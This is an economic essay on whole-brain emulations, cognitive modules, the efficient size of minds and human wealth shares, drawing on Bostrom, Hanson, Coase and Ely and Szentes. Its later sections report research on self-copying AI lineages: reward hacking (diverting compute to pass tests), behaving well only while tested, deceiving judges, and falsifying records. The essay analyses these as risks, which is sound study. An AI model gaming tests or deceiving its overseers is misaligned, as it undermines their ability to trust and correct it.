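### From hired arithmetic to hired decisions

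The scenario begins with emulated people who make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience and artificial intelligence improve until engineers can isolate partial minds, which Bostrom calls cognitive modules, and connect them to modules from other people's brains. The modules may need training first. If each brain stores information in its own way, a language module from one person can't simply read another person's memories.

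Training every pair of modules separately would be expensive, since ten modules form 45 pairs. If all ten learn a common standard, engineers need to train each one only once. Modules that follow the standard are easier to combine, so their owners earn more, which gives other owners a reason to adopt it. If several standards survive, Bostrom expects some modules to specialise in translating between them. A large lineage might not need an industry standard, because its members start with identical brains and could probably exchange modules with little training.

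Emulations then begin to outsource mental work. One rents time on an arithmetic module to do her accounts. Later she rents a language module to put her thoughts into words, and eventually she lets a certified executive module read her goals and manage her money and personal life. Each purchase makes sense if the module does the job better for the price. Some emulations will prefer to keep doing everything themselves, and Bostrom compares them to hobbyists who enjoy growing their own vegetables or knitting their own cardigans. These emulations are less efficient, so he expects their rivals to outcompete them over time.

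People who use calculators keep the part of the brain that can add. Likewise, an emulation who uses other software for a task would lose her own circuits for it only if an engineer removed them, and the motive would be to save on hardware rent. Software can skip many of the calculations for neurons that are not firing, but it still has to hold their connections in memory. If the unused circuits take up a fifth of each emulation's memory, removing them lets hardware that held four emulations hold five, so an emulation who keeps them pays 25% more for hardware than one who doesn't. Nobody knows whether an engineer could remove them without harming other abilities, since the circuits that produce speech, for example, may also help a person to think.

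Outsourcing decisions is a more serious step than outsourcing arithmetic. An emulation who rents an arithmetic module still chooses what to buy and why. Once an executive module makes her choices, little of her may remain except a list of goals that other modules serve.

### The most efficient size for a mind

The crucial premise is that a whole human-like mind is not the most efficient unit for most work. Bostrom does not claim to know that this is true. He allows that a mathematics module might work only with a particular language module, and both only with a particular executive module, so that modules could hardly be standardised. Bundles of roughly human size would then be the most efficient. But human minds developed under biological limits that prevented brains from copying modules or sending high-bandwidth signals to each other. Without those limits, the best unit might be a single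 module, a vast colony of modules, or something as complex as a human mind but organised very differently.

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked a similar question about companies: why do they exist when markets can already coordinate production? He answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each transaction. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, under which a worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. Directing people has costs too, and a manager with more to direct makes more mistakes. The firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying out that transaction on the market.

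Bostrom cites Coase in a footnote but does not develop the comparison. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026), a paper on how to organise AI systems, uses it to argue against making every parameter of a system a separate module that competes with all the others. Such competition uses up computing power, because the system has to evaluate each module and continually reallocate resources. Modules should therefore grow until coordination inside them takes as many resources as competition between them.

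The same comparison works for an emulated mind. Suppose a whole mind costs 100 units a day to run, including the cost of coordinating its own parts. One component costs 30, and making the components work together costs c. The whole mind survives if it is cheaper than a team of k components that does the same work, which means that

30k + c > 100

| Components the job needs | Cost before coordination | The whole mind survives if |
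|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | c is more than 70 |
| 2 | 60 | c is more than 40 |
| 3 | 90 | c is more than 10 |
| 4 | 120 | c is anything, even zero |

A business that needs only a translator would stop using whole minds unless the coordination cost were very high. A contract lawyer might need to write, remember case law and guess what the other side wants. If those abilities take three components, she keeps her job if coordination costs more than 10. If a job needs four components, they cost more than she does even before coordination costs are added. That could happen if each component needed its own copy of circuits that a whole mind needs only once.

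Coordination also tends to cost more as the number of components rises. If every pair in a team of three has to exchange information at a cost of 3 units per pair, the team costs 99 and replaces the lawyer. At 4 units per pair, it costs 102 and she stays. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in teams of AI agents, where efficiency changes non-linearly as the team grows, and suggests that a fixed communication structure can limit the overhead.

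Coase's argument also suggests that emulations would first hire out mental work they can specify exactly, such as arithmetic. Managing a life is harder to hire out, because an emulation can't say in advance everything it will want from an adviser over the next ten years, and Coase expected people to prefer a worker they can direct when the details have to be settled later. Outsourcing might therefore stop before the executive module, leaving emulations who hire out their accounts and correspondence but still run their own affairs.

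Firms protect whole minds less than this may suggest, though. Coase compared markets and firms as ways of coordinating separate workers, and a firm could own a collection of modules and direct them itself. In the example, c is the cost of the cheaper method. To survive, a whole mind has to do better than both modules coordinated through a market and modules directed by a firm.

### What teams of AI agents suggest about coordination

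Experiments with AI agents provide some evidence of how much performance suffers when mental work is divided. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving each the same tools and computing budget. A single agent keeps everything it has seen in one memory, while members of a team have to compress what they know into messages, which loses some information.

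The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, which divides easily into pieces, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. In a planning task where each step depended on earlier ones, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Independent agents with no one checking their work multiplied errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for agents under a central coordinator.

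These experiments support the idea that some work is better done by a single mind. But each team member was a complete language model, so Kim and colleagues measured the loss from dividing work, not the saving from using smaller workers. In the example, their results are evidence about c but not about whether a component costs 30 units or 3. The teams also communicated by text, which is slower than the direct links between brain models that Bostrom imagines.

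Faster links could favour either small or large modules. Coase noted in 1937 that the telephone made it cheaper both to use a market and to run a firm, so it could make firms smaller or larger depending on which cost fell more. Economists now disagree about AI for much the same reason. *Going Headless?* (2026) argues that AI agents make it cheap to assemble services from several suppliers, so customers will pay less for a ready-made bundle. *The Headless Firm* (2026) also predicts smaller firms, but suggests that parts which depend on the same complex records may stay together.

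Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, attribute many limits on the size of a firm to its human workers, who can't put everything they know into words and mostly dislike work. AI agents might have neither problem, in which case a few large firms could spread across many industries. Minds might likewise grow rather than split if two emulated brains could exchange signals fast enough to work as one. These predictions give no reason to think that the most efficient size for a mind would be that of a human brain. If human-sized minds survive, it will probably be because they already exist and function.

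### Hanson's case for human-like software

In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson argues that human minds now compete with computers at a disadvantage, because our mental software can run only on brains, and computer hardware improves much faster than brains do. Emulation would remove this disadvantage by letting both kinds of software run on the same machines, and the better software for each task would then win.

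People argue that human-like software would lose even then, because other software could avoid human biases, have a more reliable memory, communicate more widely and be easier to modify. Hanson replies that these arguments count just as much against the software we already write, so they do not show that human minds have an overall disadvantage against known competitors. His reply is fair about modification, since large programs are hard to change safely. It is less convincing about memory, because databases already store information far more reliably than any person. He could still be right about overall performance, since few jobs consist only of remembering things.

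In August 2017 Hanson ran two informal polls of his Twitter followers. Only about a quarter of respondents expected software like that in our brains to lose badly to software like what people write now. He concluded that people who expect human minds to lose are mostly counting on an entirely new category of software. The polls are evidence only of his followers' opinions.

A designer who is free to build any sort of mind must do at least as well as one who has to build a human-like mind. But the free designer might still start with a human mind, because it works and she doesn't know how to build anything better.

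In another post, *A Tangled Task Future*, Hanson explains why that might remain so for a long time. He calls a task tangled if it must be coordinated in detail with many other tasks. Managing people, judging quality and planning are usually tangled, while monitoring a machine or moving objects is less so. Coordination is easier inside one person's head than between people, so tangled tasks tend to be given to one person or one team. Automation begins with the least tangled tasks and proceeds more slowly with the rest.

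*A Tangled Task Future* argues that human minds have two advantages in tangled work. First, people have spent thousands of years fitting languages, laws, tools and firms to them. Second, they contain a wide range of mental tools that work together unusually well, because evolution could not add many tools to a small brain but had a long time to improve the connections between them. Organisations tend to write less integrated software, with a structure that mirrors how their departments communicate. If Hanson is right, a company with a substitute for every human mental ability could still struggle to combine those substitutes into a good manager.

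This argument implies only that parts of a human mind would survive, not a whole person. Hanson expects future workers to keep two central networks of the human brain, one for attention and decisions and the other for memory and self-reflection, while new modules plug into them. A commenter on Hanson's post imagines a help-line worker who recognises that a caller is angry but no longer minds being insulted, and a programmer without sexual desire or hopes of glory. Such workers might count as winners in Hanson's contest and still strike most people as barely human. Another commenter thinks that large organisations will still need speech and higher thought, and compares them to the human body. Human cells have kept much of the machinery that single-celled organisms use, as the commenter notes, but they no longer live on their own.

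### Emulations against purpose-built AI

Hanson's argument is weaker against today's AI systems than against programs that a company's departments write piece by piece. Developers train a large AI model as one network on a vast range of human writing, so its abilities develop together. The model can also use existing languages, contracts and computer tools because it has learned from people who use them. Both of the human mind's advantages therefore shrink. AI systems already interpret documents, advise people and write plans, which Hanson placed among the more tangled kinds of work.

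Cost is an even bigger problem for emulations. Schons estimated that a human-scale brain model would need 20,000 processors, and in 2026 a suitable processor rents for roughly $2 an hour. The following figures cover only the processors and assume the emulation runs at human speed.

| Computing needed | Processors | Cost per hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons's estimate | 20,000 | $40,000 | $350 million |
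| 200 times less | 100 | $200 | $1.75 million |
| Hanson's assumption in 1994, 10,000 times less | 2 | $4 | $35,000 |

A firm can hire a senior professional for about $200 an hour, so on the first estimate emulation would have to become about 200 times cheaper to compete with biological humans. If hardware prices halved every two years, that would take about 15 years. But the same fall in prices would also make AI cheaper. Emulations can catch up with AI only if engineers find ways to run a brain model with fewer operations, and do so faster than AI developers improve their own systems.

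The hardware for a single emulation could run 1,250 copies of an AI model that needs 16 processors per copy, or 200 copies of a much larger model that needs 100. An employer would choose the emulation only if its work were worth more than that of all the copies combined, which is hard to imagine for legal drafting or programming. On Hanson's older figure, the costs are much closer. A 2,000-word memo takes an AI system about 3,000 tokens, or word fragments, which cost between 3 and 9 cents at prices of $10 to $30 per million. If the system produces a hundred times as much text while it thinks, the memo costs $3 to $9. An emulation that spends three hours on the memo costs $12 at the lowest price in the table and $120,000 at the highest.

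Speed may also be a problem. Detailed brain models typically advance in steps of about a tenth of a millisecond, and the processors have to exchange results before the next step. At a thousand times human speed, each step would have to finish in a ten-millionth of a second, during which light travels only 30 metres. Processors in a building with 20,000 of them could hardly exchange results that quickly. The very fast emulations that Hanson expects would need far more compact hardware, or a model that needs much less communication between its parts.

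Engineers might reduce these costs by training a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation. An imitation of the emulated lawyer might then be her cheapest competitor. The network might fairly easily learn to predict what she would say in the next few seconds. Learning how her opinions would change over ten years is much harder, and might require running the original emulation for ten subjective years to provide examples. A network that matched only her behaviour would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

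Emulations seem most likely to win work where the customer wants a particular person. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) calls this part of the economy relational, and its examples are authors with devoted readers, community leaders, and jobs built on relationships with clients. It argues that biological humans may keep such jobs if people see AI as a poor substitute for a conscious being. Some readers might extend this preference to an emulation of a favourite dead novelist, but others would see it as another machine, and a living novelist would cost far less to employ.

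Outside such work, emulations might need a government that restricted advanced AI but allowed people to copy brains. A founder might also pay a great deal to have an emulation of herself run her company after her death. This would be risky because small errors in how the emulation learns could change its personality, much as years on a drug might.

### What changes if AI comes first

If emulation arrives after advanced AI, as now seems likely, emulated people will enter a labour market where AI already does most of the work they could do. AI might do the research that makes emulation possible and might make it much cheaper, but few employers would have a reason to fund billions of copies.

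Selection among lineages would therefore matter much less. Employers would gain little from finding the most willing volunteer, or from editing out her wish for a holiday, if neither she nor her edited copy could compete with AI. The workforce could become less human without anyone altering a human mind, because people and their copies would no longer do much of the work. An emulation with enough money could stay as human as she liked, but very few might be able to afford it, since on the highest estimate in the table she would need $350 million a year to keep running.

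Biological humans would still face the problem of wages, since Hanson's growth model applies to AI as well as to emulations. If AI is cheaper than emulation would have been, the most an employer will pay a person for the same work is also lower. Emulated and biological people would then both have to live mainly on property, public support, or work for customers who wanted a human.

### A productive economy with nobody in it

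A workforce of modules or AI systems might also lack consciousness, though there are arguments on both sides. *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness* (2025) explains the purpose of awareness of one's own experience through the evolutionary history of living organisms, which machines do not share. It concludes that engineers could build systems of any level of intelligence without such awareness. If that is right, emulations might still need it because they are copies of evolved brains. Awareness would then survive competition among whole emulations but could be lost through competition from modules or AI.

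*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) argues that anyone who says a task requires consciousness must explain why unconscious processing could not do it equally well. Its example is that people form lasting relationships with AI companions, which are probably not conscious. This is useful evidence only if the companions lack consciousness, which is one of the points in dispute.

Competition might instead preserve consciousness by accident. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) accepts that intelligence and consciousness can occur separately, but suggests that general intelligence might need the same design features that produce consciousness. If so, an economy that rewarded general intelligence would be full of conscious workers. In the outsourcing scenario, however, no single module has to be generally intelligent. One does arithmetic, another writes sentences, and only the system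 as a whole has general intelligence.

The arrangement as a whole might be conscious even if its modules were not. Bostrom doubts that we should assume so, and compares it to a corporation or a state, which can be extremely complex without having experiences beyond those of its members. The comparison is imperfect because employees exchange far less information than the parts of a brain do, so modules with very fast links might resemble a brain more than a corporation. Removing a single module is a much smaller change, and nobody thinks a neurosurgeon harms someone by removing one that causes epilepsy if the rest of the brain works better without it.

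Outside observers might not notice the change. A hired language module could keep producing warm, convincing sentences about an emulation's feelings after most of that emulation's mind was gone. Those sentences would be weaker evidence of experience than a whole emulation's reports, because a system assembled from parts of different brains does not reproduce the causes of any one person's reports.

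If consciousness disappeared, Bostrom would call the resulting society uninhabited, however rich and inventive it was. A later version of the passage, which Raemon (2022) quotes in *Takeoff & Takeover*, describes it as "A Disneyland with no children." The disaster would be that the society kept producing wealth with no one left who could benefit from it. Bostrom does not object to machines replacing biological humans, since he sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon. He would count a society of conscious emulations whose welfare mattered as inhabited.

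The same unconscious machines could be welcome if conscious beings remained to enjoy what they made. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* recommends building AI that no theory of consciousness could count as conscious, so that humans would keep all the value that depends on experience, and machines would develop more as helpers than as replacements. Bostrom also accepts that robots without feelings, even robots that own property, could leave conscious beings better off by adding to the supply of resources. Those beings would lose out only if the robots also took resources the beings needed.

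## Whether market prices would hold back self-copying minds

An emulation can spread by doing work that people want to pay for, or by using its position to get more copies of itself made. Usually the two go together, because employers order more copies of a good worker. But an emulation with some say over what its employer buys can get copies of itself made even when they aren't the best choice. Suppose two emulated managers do the hiring at similar firms. One always picks the best candidate, while the other picks copies of herself in close calls. The second manager's firm earns slightly less, so its owner would rather employ the first. But if he can't tell them apart, the second will soon have more copies.

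This conflict hardly arises for a lineage that pays for new copies out of its own wages, because it has to please customers to earn those wages. It arises when a mind directs someone else's resources. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) ask whether prices would keep such minds in check. They model machines that run on AI, not emulations, and are pessimistic unless buyers can see exactly what each machine will do.

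### A machine that builds copies of itself

In the model, each firm uses one machine, which consists of a unit of hardware and its software. The firm decides how much electricity the machine gets. The machine turns the electricity into output, which can be new machines or goods for people, and the software determines the split. A machine of type h puts its first h units of output into new machines and the rest into goods. It also loads its own software onto every machine it builds, so the new machines have the same type. Each machine lasts for one period, so the population stays the same size only if each machine builds one replacement.

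In what Ely and Szentes regard as a best case for humans, people own all the firms and electricity and can unplug any machine.

The supply of electricity is fixed, and each extra unit adds less to a machine's output than the one before. Suppose the economy has 100 units of electricity, and a machine that gets e units produces 4e / (1 + e) units of output. People get the most goods if 100 machines of type 1 share the electricity equally. Each machine then produces two units of output, one of which is used to replace it, so 100 units of goods are left for people. With 150 machines, total output would rise from 200 to 240 units, but replacing the machines would use 150 of them, leaving only 90.

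A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which every market clears and no firm can gain by using more or less electricity, entering the market or leaving it. In the example, a unit of electricity costs one unit of goods. A firm sells its one unit of goods to pay for electricity, and the new machine replaces the old one, so the firm's profit is zero.

An equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if machines of another type, when too few to affect prices, cannot multiply faster than the existing ones. A software error in a single batch might produce such machines.

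### When buyers can see a machine's type

If buyers can see each machine's type, different types can sell at different prices. Suppose a machine of type 1 sells for one unit of goods and nobody will pay for a type above 1. A firm with a machine of type 1.01 could run it, but the machine would produce only 0.99 units of goods, the electricity would cost 1 unit, and the new machines it made would be worthless. The firm would lose 0.01 units, so it leaves the machine off and the type dies out. People still get their 100 units of goods.

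This requires buyers to pay less for the self-promoting types. If every type sold for the same price, the efficient outcome would still be a competitive equilibrium, but machines of type 1.01 would get as much electricity as the others and would spread. Ely and Szentes prove that prices exist which make the efficient outcome stable, but not that a market would settle on them.

### When buyers have to estimate it

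If buyers cannot tell types apart at all, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity. A machine of type 1.01 then builds 1% more copies than its rivals in every generation. Its owner may have no reason to object, because if a machine sells for one unit of goods, she sells .01 more machines and .01 fewer goods, and her income is unchanged.

The only stable equilibrium in this case is one where machines build nothing except machines:

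| | Efficient economy | Collapsed economy |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 100 | 300 |
| Electricity per machine | 1 | 1/3 |
| Output per machine | 2 | 1 |
| New machines | 100 | 300 |
| Goods for people | 100 | 0 |

In the collapsed economy, each machine gets just enough electricity to replace itself, so no other type can multiply faster. People still own all the machines and electricity, but both are worth nothing.

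Ely and Szentes think the most realistic case lies between these two. Before buying a machine, a buyer sees a reading of how many machines its parent built, and the reading contains some error. Any reading that a parent of type 1 could have produced earns the full price. Only a reading above that range gives a self-promoting machine away. To be cautious, they assume that buyers then destroy all its offspring. Its growth factor per generation is therefore at least

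h × (the chance that its reading stays in the normal range)

Suppose errors range from -1 to 1, and their likelihood falls in a straight line from a peak at zero to nothing at the limits. A machine of type 1.01 builds 1% more copies. Its reading leaves the normal range only if the error is above .99, which has a probability of .01² / 2, or .00005. This penalty lowers its growth factor from 1.01 to about 1.00995. Halving the deviation halves the growth advantage but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so a small enough deviation always spreads.

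This argument holds no matter how accurate the readings are. Ely and Szentes conclude that with any lack of transparency, humans consume nothing in the only stable equilibrium. Hadfield and Koh call this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, which says that competitive markets lead to efficient outcomes.

The theorem does not say how long the collapse would take, and accuracy makes an enormous difference to that. With errors of the same shape as before, the types that spread fastest would do so at these rates:

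| Largest possible error | Fastest-growing type | Gain per generation | Generations from one in a million to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | 32% | 50 |
| .1 | 1.01 | .5% | 2,800 |
| .01 | 1.0001 | .005% | 276,000 |

Once errors are fairly small, making the readings ten times more accurate makes the fastest invader spread about 100 times more slowly. If each generation lasts a month, the last row equals about 23,000 years. These rates assume buyers destroy the offspring of every machine they catch, so self-promoting types would spread faster if buyers were more lenient.

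A single takeover would not ruin anyone either, if owners can discard surplus machines for free. In the example, a population of type 1.01 would still supply people with about 99 units of goods. Collapse through small changes would take a long series of takeovers, each by a slightly greedier type. So a market with good but imperfect monitoring might work well for a very long time, even though it is unstable in the theorem's sense.

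### What buyers and owners could do about it

The claim about "any lack of transparency" also depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose every error up to 0.1 were equally likely and larger ones were impossible. Buyers would then catch a machine of type 1.01 about 5% of the time, which would more than cancel its 1% advantage. Ely and Szentes rule this out by assuming that the likelihood of an error changes continuously with its size.

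Their buyers are also very trusting. If errors follow a bell curve, an ordinary machine could give any reading, so buyers who are certain that every machine is ordinary would pay full price for one with a reading of 2, even if errors were rarely above .01. Real buyers would be suspicious, but suspicion mostly helps against large deviations. When errors of .1 are common, a buyer can learn almost nothing about the machine from a reading of 1.01.

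A better contract could deal with small deviations too. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an early draft, says that a good contract between humans and machines should be available if the machines are risk-neutral. For example, an owner could charge a machine .01 for every .01 by which its reading exceeds 1, and pay it at the same rate for readings below 1. The errors cancel out on average, so the average penalty equals the amount the machine diverts, however small the deviation. A machine of type 1.01 would pay .01 on average.

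The machines in the model have no desires, so the prospect of a charge would not change their behaviour. Emulations do have desires, so this objection is stronger for them than for the machines it was written about. But the charge would be risky for a single emulation. If errors can reach .1, an honest worker might owe ten times what a slightly dishonest one diverts, and an emulation on subsistence wages could not pay that. A large lineage could, because the errors would average out over its members.

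The same post suggests that rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. This seems less promising, since costs that rise equally for every type would slow them all and leave their relative advantages in place. The post also suggests studying machines that multiply at the expense of other machines rather than at the expense of humans, which describes emulations well. If a manager hires copies of herself, the lineages that lose those jobs have a reason to investigate her.

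The model is also limited because owners can unplug machines but can't repair or rewrite them. Electricity is free in the collapsed economy, so anyone who had a type 1 machine and knew what it was could give it three units of electricity and get two units of goods plus a replacement. The collapse persists because nobody both has such a machine and can recognise it. A firm that kept one trustworthy emulation on file would be in a much better position.

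In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) finds that prices can restrain an AI agent even when its owner can't control what it does. The agent divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work and a task that only earns it a score, such as passing a test without solving the problem. It cares about both the score and the firm's profit. When agents throughout the economy divert more capacity, useful computing becomes scarce and firms want fewer workers, so wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful computing then earns more profit, so an agent gives up more profit by diverting it.

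This restraint can weaken if diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that destroys profits but not scores. Pinter asked four AI models for plausible figures, and the resulting estimates were that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of capacity. These estimates are guesses, since they depend largely on the figures the models gave.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Pinter holds the agent's aims fixed, while Ely and Szentes let selection change them. Prices could restrain a manager who cares about her firm's profit, and selection could still favour managers who care about it a little less.

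Owners can also pay to check what their agents do, for instance with hidden tests. In Pinter's model, more checking does not always leave people better off, because it makes useful computing more plentiful, which raises wages and lowers the profit from further useful work. But moving a little money from extra computing capacity to checking does help.

### Checking a copy against its original

Emulations would differ from these machines in how new variants arise. The model needs a supply of small changes that pass to later generations. Ely and Szentes suggest errors in copying software as a source, but those are easy to prevent. An employer can compare a new emulation with the archived file bit by bit, which reveals even the slightest change, and delete any copy that differs.

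It shows only that the copy matches the original, though. If the original manager already favours people like herself, every exact copy will too. Her employer has to detect that bias from her behaviour, and copying makes this easier. In the model, buyers judge a machine on a single reading from its parent, but an employer could pool the records of every copy in a lineage. If one manager's record is typically off by 10%, the average over 10,000 identical managers is off by only about 0.1%, so a 1% bias would stand out. A self-promoting lineage would also become easier to detect as it spread, because it would leave more records.

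Pooling requires employers to know which lineage a worker belongs to and to have accurate records of what she did. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents still lack the identity and registration systems that people and companies have, and that agents might erase or falsify their records. They cite a theoretical result that cooperation always breaks down if long-lived players can manipulate their records, though players with medium-length lives can sometimes sustain it. Emulations could live as long as somebody paid for their hardware, so tamper-proof records would matter a great deal.

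Learning is a harder problem, because an emulation stops matching its archived file as soon as it starts to run. After a few months, a manager may get into the habit of working with copies of herself because she finds that work goes more smoothly. If her employer starts each new manager from the original archive, that habit disappears when she stops running. If he saves her trained state and copies that, every later copy inherits the habit along with her skills. The pace of evolution then depends on how often employers update their archives, not on how many copies they make.

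Suppose employers update once per subjective year, and a self-promoting habit yields 1% more copies at each update. As with the 1% growth advantage considered earlier, the habit would take about 1,390 updates to spread from one in a million minds to half of them. For managers who run at a thousand times human speed, that is about 17 calendar months, short enough to fit within Hanson's brief era of emulations. Employers could slow the spread by updating less often.

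*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a similar case, in which AI systems design their own successors. These may be nothing like their parents, and humans decide how much computing each system's descendants get. Success over many generations depends on how well a system's descendants design their own descendants, so the systems that get the most computing today need not prevail. Fitness, meaning the computing that humans award, may even fall over time. But if fitness has an upper limit, and every system has some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, the population ends up at the highest fitness it can reach. An archived emulation is close to a locked copy, so archives would make selection more reliable. Whether that is good for people depends on what employers reward.

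Harris also shows that if a system can gain computing by being useful and by deceiving the people who judge it, selection will favour both usefulness and deception. Humans could reduce the risk by awarding computing for objective results instead of their own impressions. An employer who tests a trained manager before saving her state faces the same risk, because the manager may guess that she is being tested and hire fairly until the test is over. Ely and Szentes model machines that always divide their output by the same rule, and expect that more flexible strategies would only give a machine more ways to spread.

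Edits and recombination would bring larger changes. A large change should be easier to catch, since in the model the penalty grows faster than the advantage. But an edited mind has no exact original to compare it with, and a mind assembled from several people's modules has no original at all. Even if each module matched its archived file, the assembled mind could behave in a way that none of the originals did.

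Few emulations would have much chance to promote themselves at someone else's expense. A contract lawyer drafts what her client asks for and has little influence over how many lawyers the client hires. The emulations most like Ely and Szentes's machines are those that choose other minds, such as hiring managers or the executive modules that run customers' affairs in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario. An executive module that spent 1% too much on other modules of its own make might spread while still satisfying every customer. Employers could focus their checks on these positions.

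### Who decides which copies run

All of these checks assume that somebody outside the lineage controls its copying and wants it to serve people. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich argue that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish traits when foresighted buyers do the selecting. Dog breeders, for example, often select for obedience. But Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that reproduce without human supervision could be very dangerous.

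A 2026 abstract reposted by The Living Library makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction and set the criteria for success, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which open competition determines them. It reports that selfish copying in open digital environments reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

There is little evidence yet from markets. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents answered arithmetic problems in a market that rewarded either accuracy or brief use of computing. The conditions for selection were deliberately built into the experiment, so it can show how selection works once they hold, but not whether they would arise in an ordinary market.

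An emulation economy could contain both of the abstract's scenarios. An employer who owns an archive and orders copies from it is a breeder. Emulations who own their hardware and copy themselves are closer to an ecosystem, although they still have to earn enough to pay for electricity. If their customers are other emulations, pleasing them may not produce anything for biological humans.

People would then need some other way to make serving them worthwhile. In the model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), an AI lineage that serves humans copies itself more slowly, but people can compensate it with rewards and help in recovering from shocks. If they can't direct these benefits to the lineages that serve them, selection never favours service, because selfish lineages get the same benefits without slowing their copying. If they can direct them well enough, selection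 can favour lineages that serve people fully. The incentive weakens when benefits also reach lineages that don't serve people, or when a lineage can recover without help. An emulated lineage with backups on its own hardware could restore itself after most accidents, so people would have less to offer it.

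## The share of income and wealth left to biological humans

Biological humans can reward the emulation lineages that serve them only if they have income or wealth to do it with. In Hanson's growth model, their wages fall with the price of hardware, so most of their income would soon have to come from property. They could end up very rich or unable to afford a room, depending on what they own and how prices change.

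### Wages, shares and consumption

Four quantities are easy to confuse. A human wage is what a biological person earns from work. The human labour share is the fraction of all income that biological people receive as wages. The human wealth share is the fraction of all assets that biological people own. Human consumption is the amount of goods and services biological people use. In the made-up example below, the human population stays the same while emulations make the economy 100 times larger.

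| | Before emulations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 10,000 |
| Wages of biological humans | 60 | 6 |
| Wages of emulations | 0 | 5,994 |
| Income from property | 40 | 4,000 |
| Fraction of property that biological humans own | 100% | 60% |
| Total income of biological humans | 100 | 2,406 |

Human wages fall by nine tenths, the human labour share falls from 60% to 0.06%, and the human share of wealth falls from 100% to 60%. But total human income rises 24-fold, and so does consumption if people spend the same fraction of their income as before. Even if humans owned only 5% of the property, their total income would be 206 units, about twice what it was at the start. Someone who owned no property would still lose nine tenths of their income.

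In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that biological humans will live far from the emulations' cities, mostly in "a comfortable retirement on their em-economy investments". Humans start from a strong position because, he writes later in the book, they originally owned everything the new economy grew from, including its real estate, stocks, bonds and patents. He thinks most people will gain materially, but that copies of a tiny fraction of humanity will dominate the new society and everyone else will have much less influence than before.

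Hanson regards this as a break with history. When modern humans appeared, nearly all their close relatives died out. Foragers did better when farming spread, since many took up farming or had children with farmers, and the gains from industry spread more widely still. He thinks this happened because latecomers got better at copying the pioneers and economies came to need more kinds of people. But an economy that can fill its jobs with copies of a thousand people has less need for everyone else.

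### Whether rich retirees are marginal

Hanson and Caplan came close to agreeing about this in 2011. Writing for Econlib that year, Caplan summed up their shared view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon argued that human living standards would keep rising, while Thomas Malthus thought population growth would hold wages near subsistence. On this view, machines will vastly outnumber people and earn only enough to cover their upkeep, while people will live much better because they own land, capital and many robots.

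In his 2016 review for Econlib, Caplan objected to Hanson's use of the word "marginalized" for biological humans. He argued that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginal if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, even if none of them ever ran a company. Hanson agreed on Overcoming Bias that biological humans could own most of the emulations' world for a while, and so direct how it used its spare resources. He had chosen the word because people at his talks complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action, even when they understood who would own that world.

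Much of the disagreement is about how long biological humans would keep their wealth. In a later summary for Econlib, Caplan calls them "true rentiers", meaning people who live entirely on income from property, and says they would hold most of the wealth. Hanson presents this only as a reasonable hope for the year or two that the emulation era lasts. Caplan thinks emulations with human-like minds would probably seize the property, but he expects employers to choose docile ones.

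Ownership also doesn't guarantee control. When a reader of Caplan's review suggested that biological humans would be in control from the beginning, Hanson told him to consider how much control stockholders really have over public companies. A retiree with shares in a firm of emulations running at a thousand times her speed would be in a weaker position than most stockholders today, because the managers would live through about 250 years between quarterly reports.

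### How quickly a wealth share can shrink

An owner who earns a return r on her wealth and reinvests a fraction a of it makes her wealth grow at the rate ar. Emulations and others who reinvest a fraction b make theirs grow at br. The ratio of the first group's wealth to the second's therefore changes at the rate

(a − b)r

Say that biological humans start with 90% of all wealth and reinvest 90% of their returns, while their rivals reinvest everything. The ratio starts at 9 to 1 and shrinks at a rate of 0.1r. The two groups are equal when 9e<sup>−0.1rt</sup> = 1, which gives

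t = ln 9 / 0.1r

If r is 45% a year, the growth rate in Hanson's model, parity comes after about 49 years. If wealth doubles every month, r is about 8.3 a year and parity comes after about 2.6 years.

In either case human wealth has by then grown 387 million-fold, and so has human consumption, which is always a tenth of the returns. A higher return brings parity sooner but does not change how rich people are when it arrives. What they reinvest changes both:

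| Humans reinvest | Parity at 45% a year | Parity with monthly doubling | Growth in human wealth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years | 6 months | 9-fold |
| 90% | 49 years | 2.6 years | 387 million-fold |
| 99% | 488 years | 26 years | About 10<sup>94</sup>-fold |

The last row is physically impossible, because the economy would run out of matter first. People who reinvested 99% of their returns would still own most of the world when growth slowed. If they reinvested 90% and the economy doubled every month, they would own about 80% after one year and 63% after two. Hanson's claim that they could own most of the emulation economy for a while therefore holds up well over the period he has in mind.

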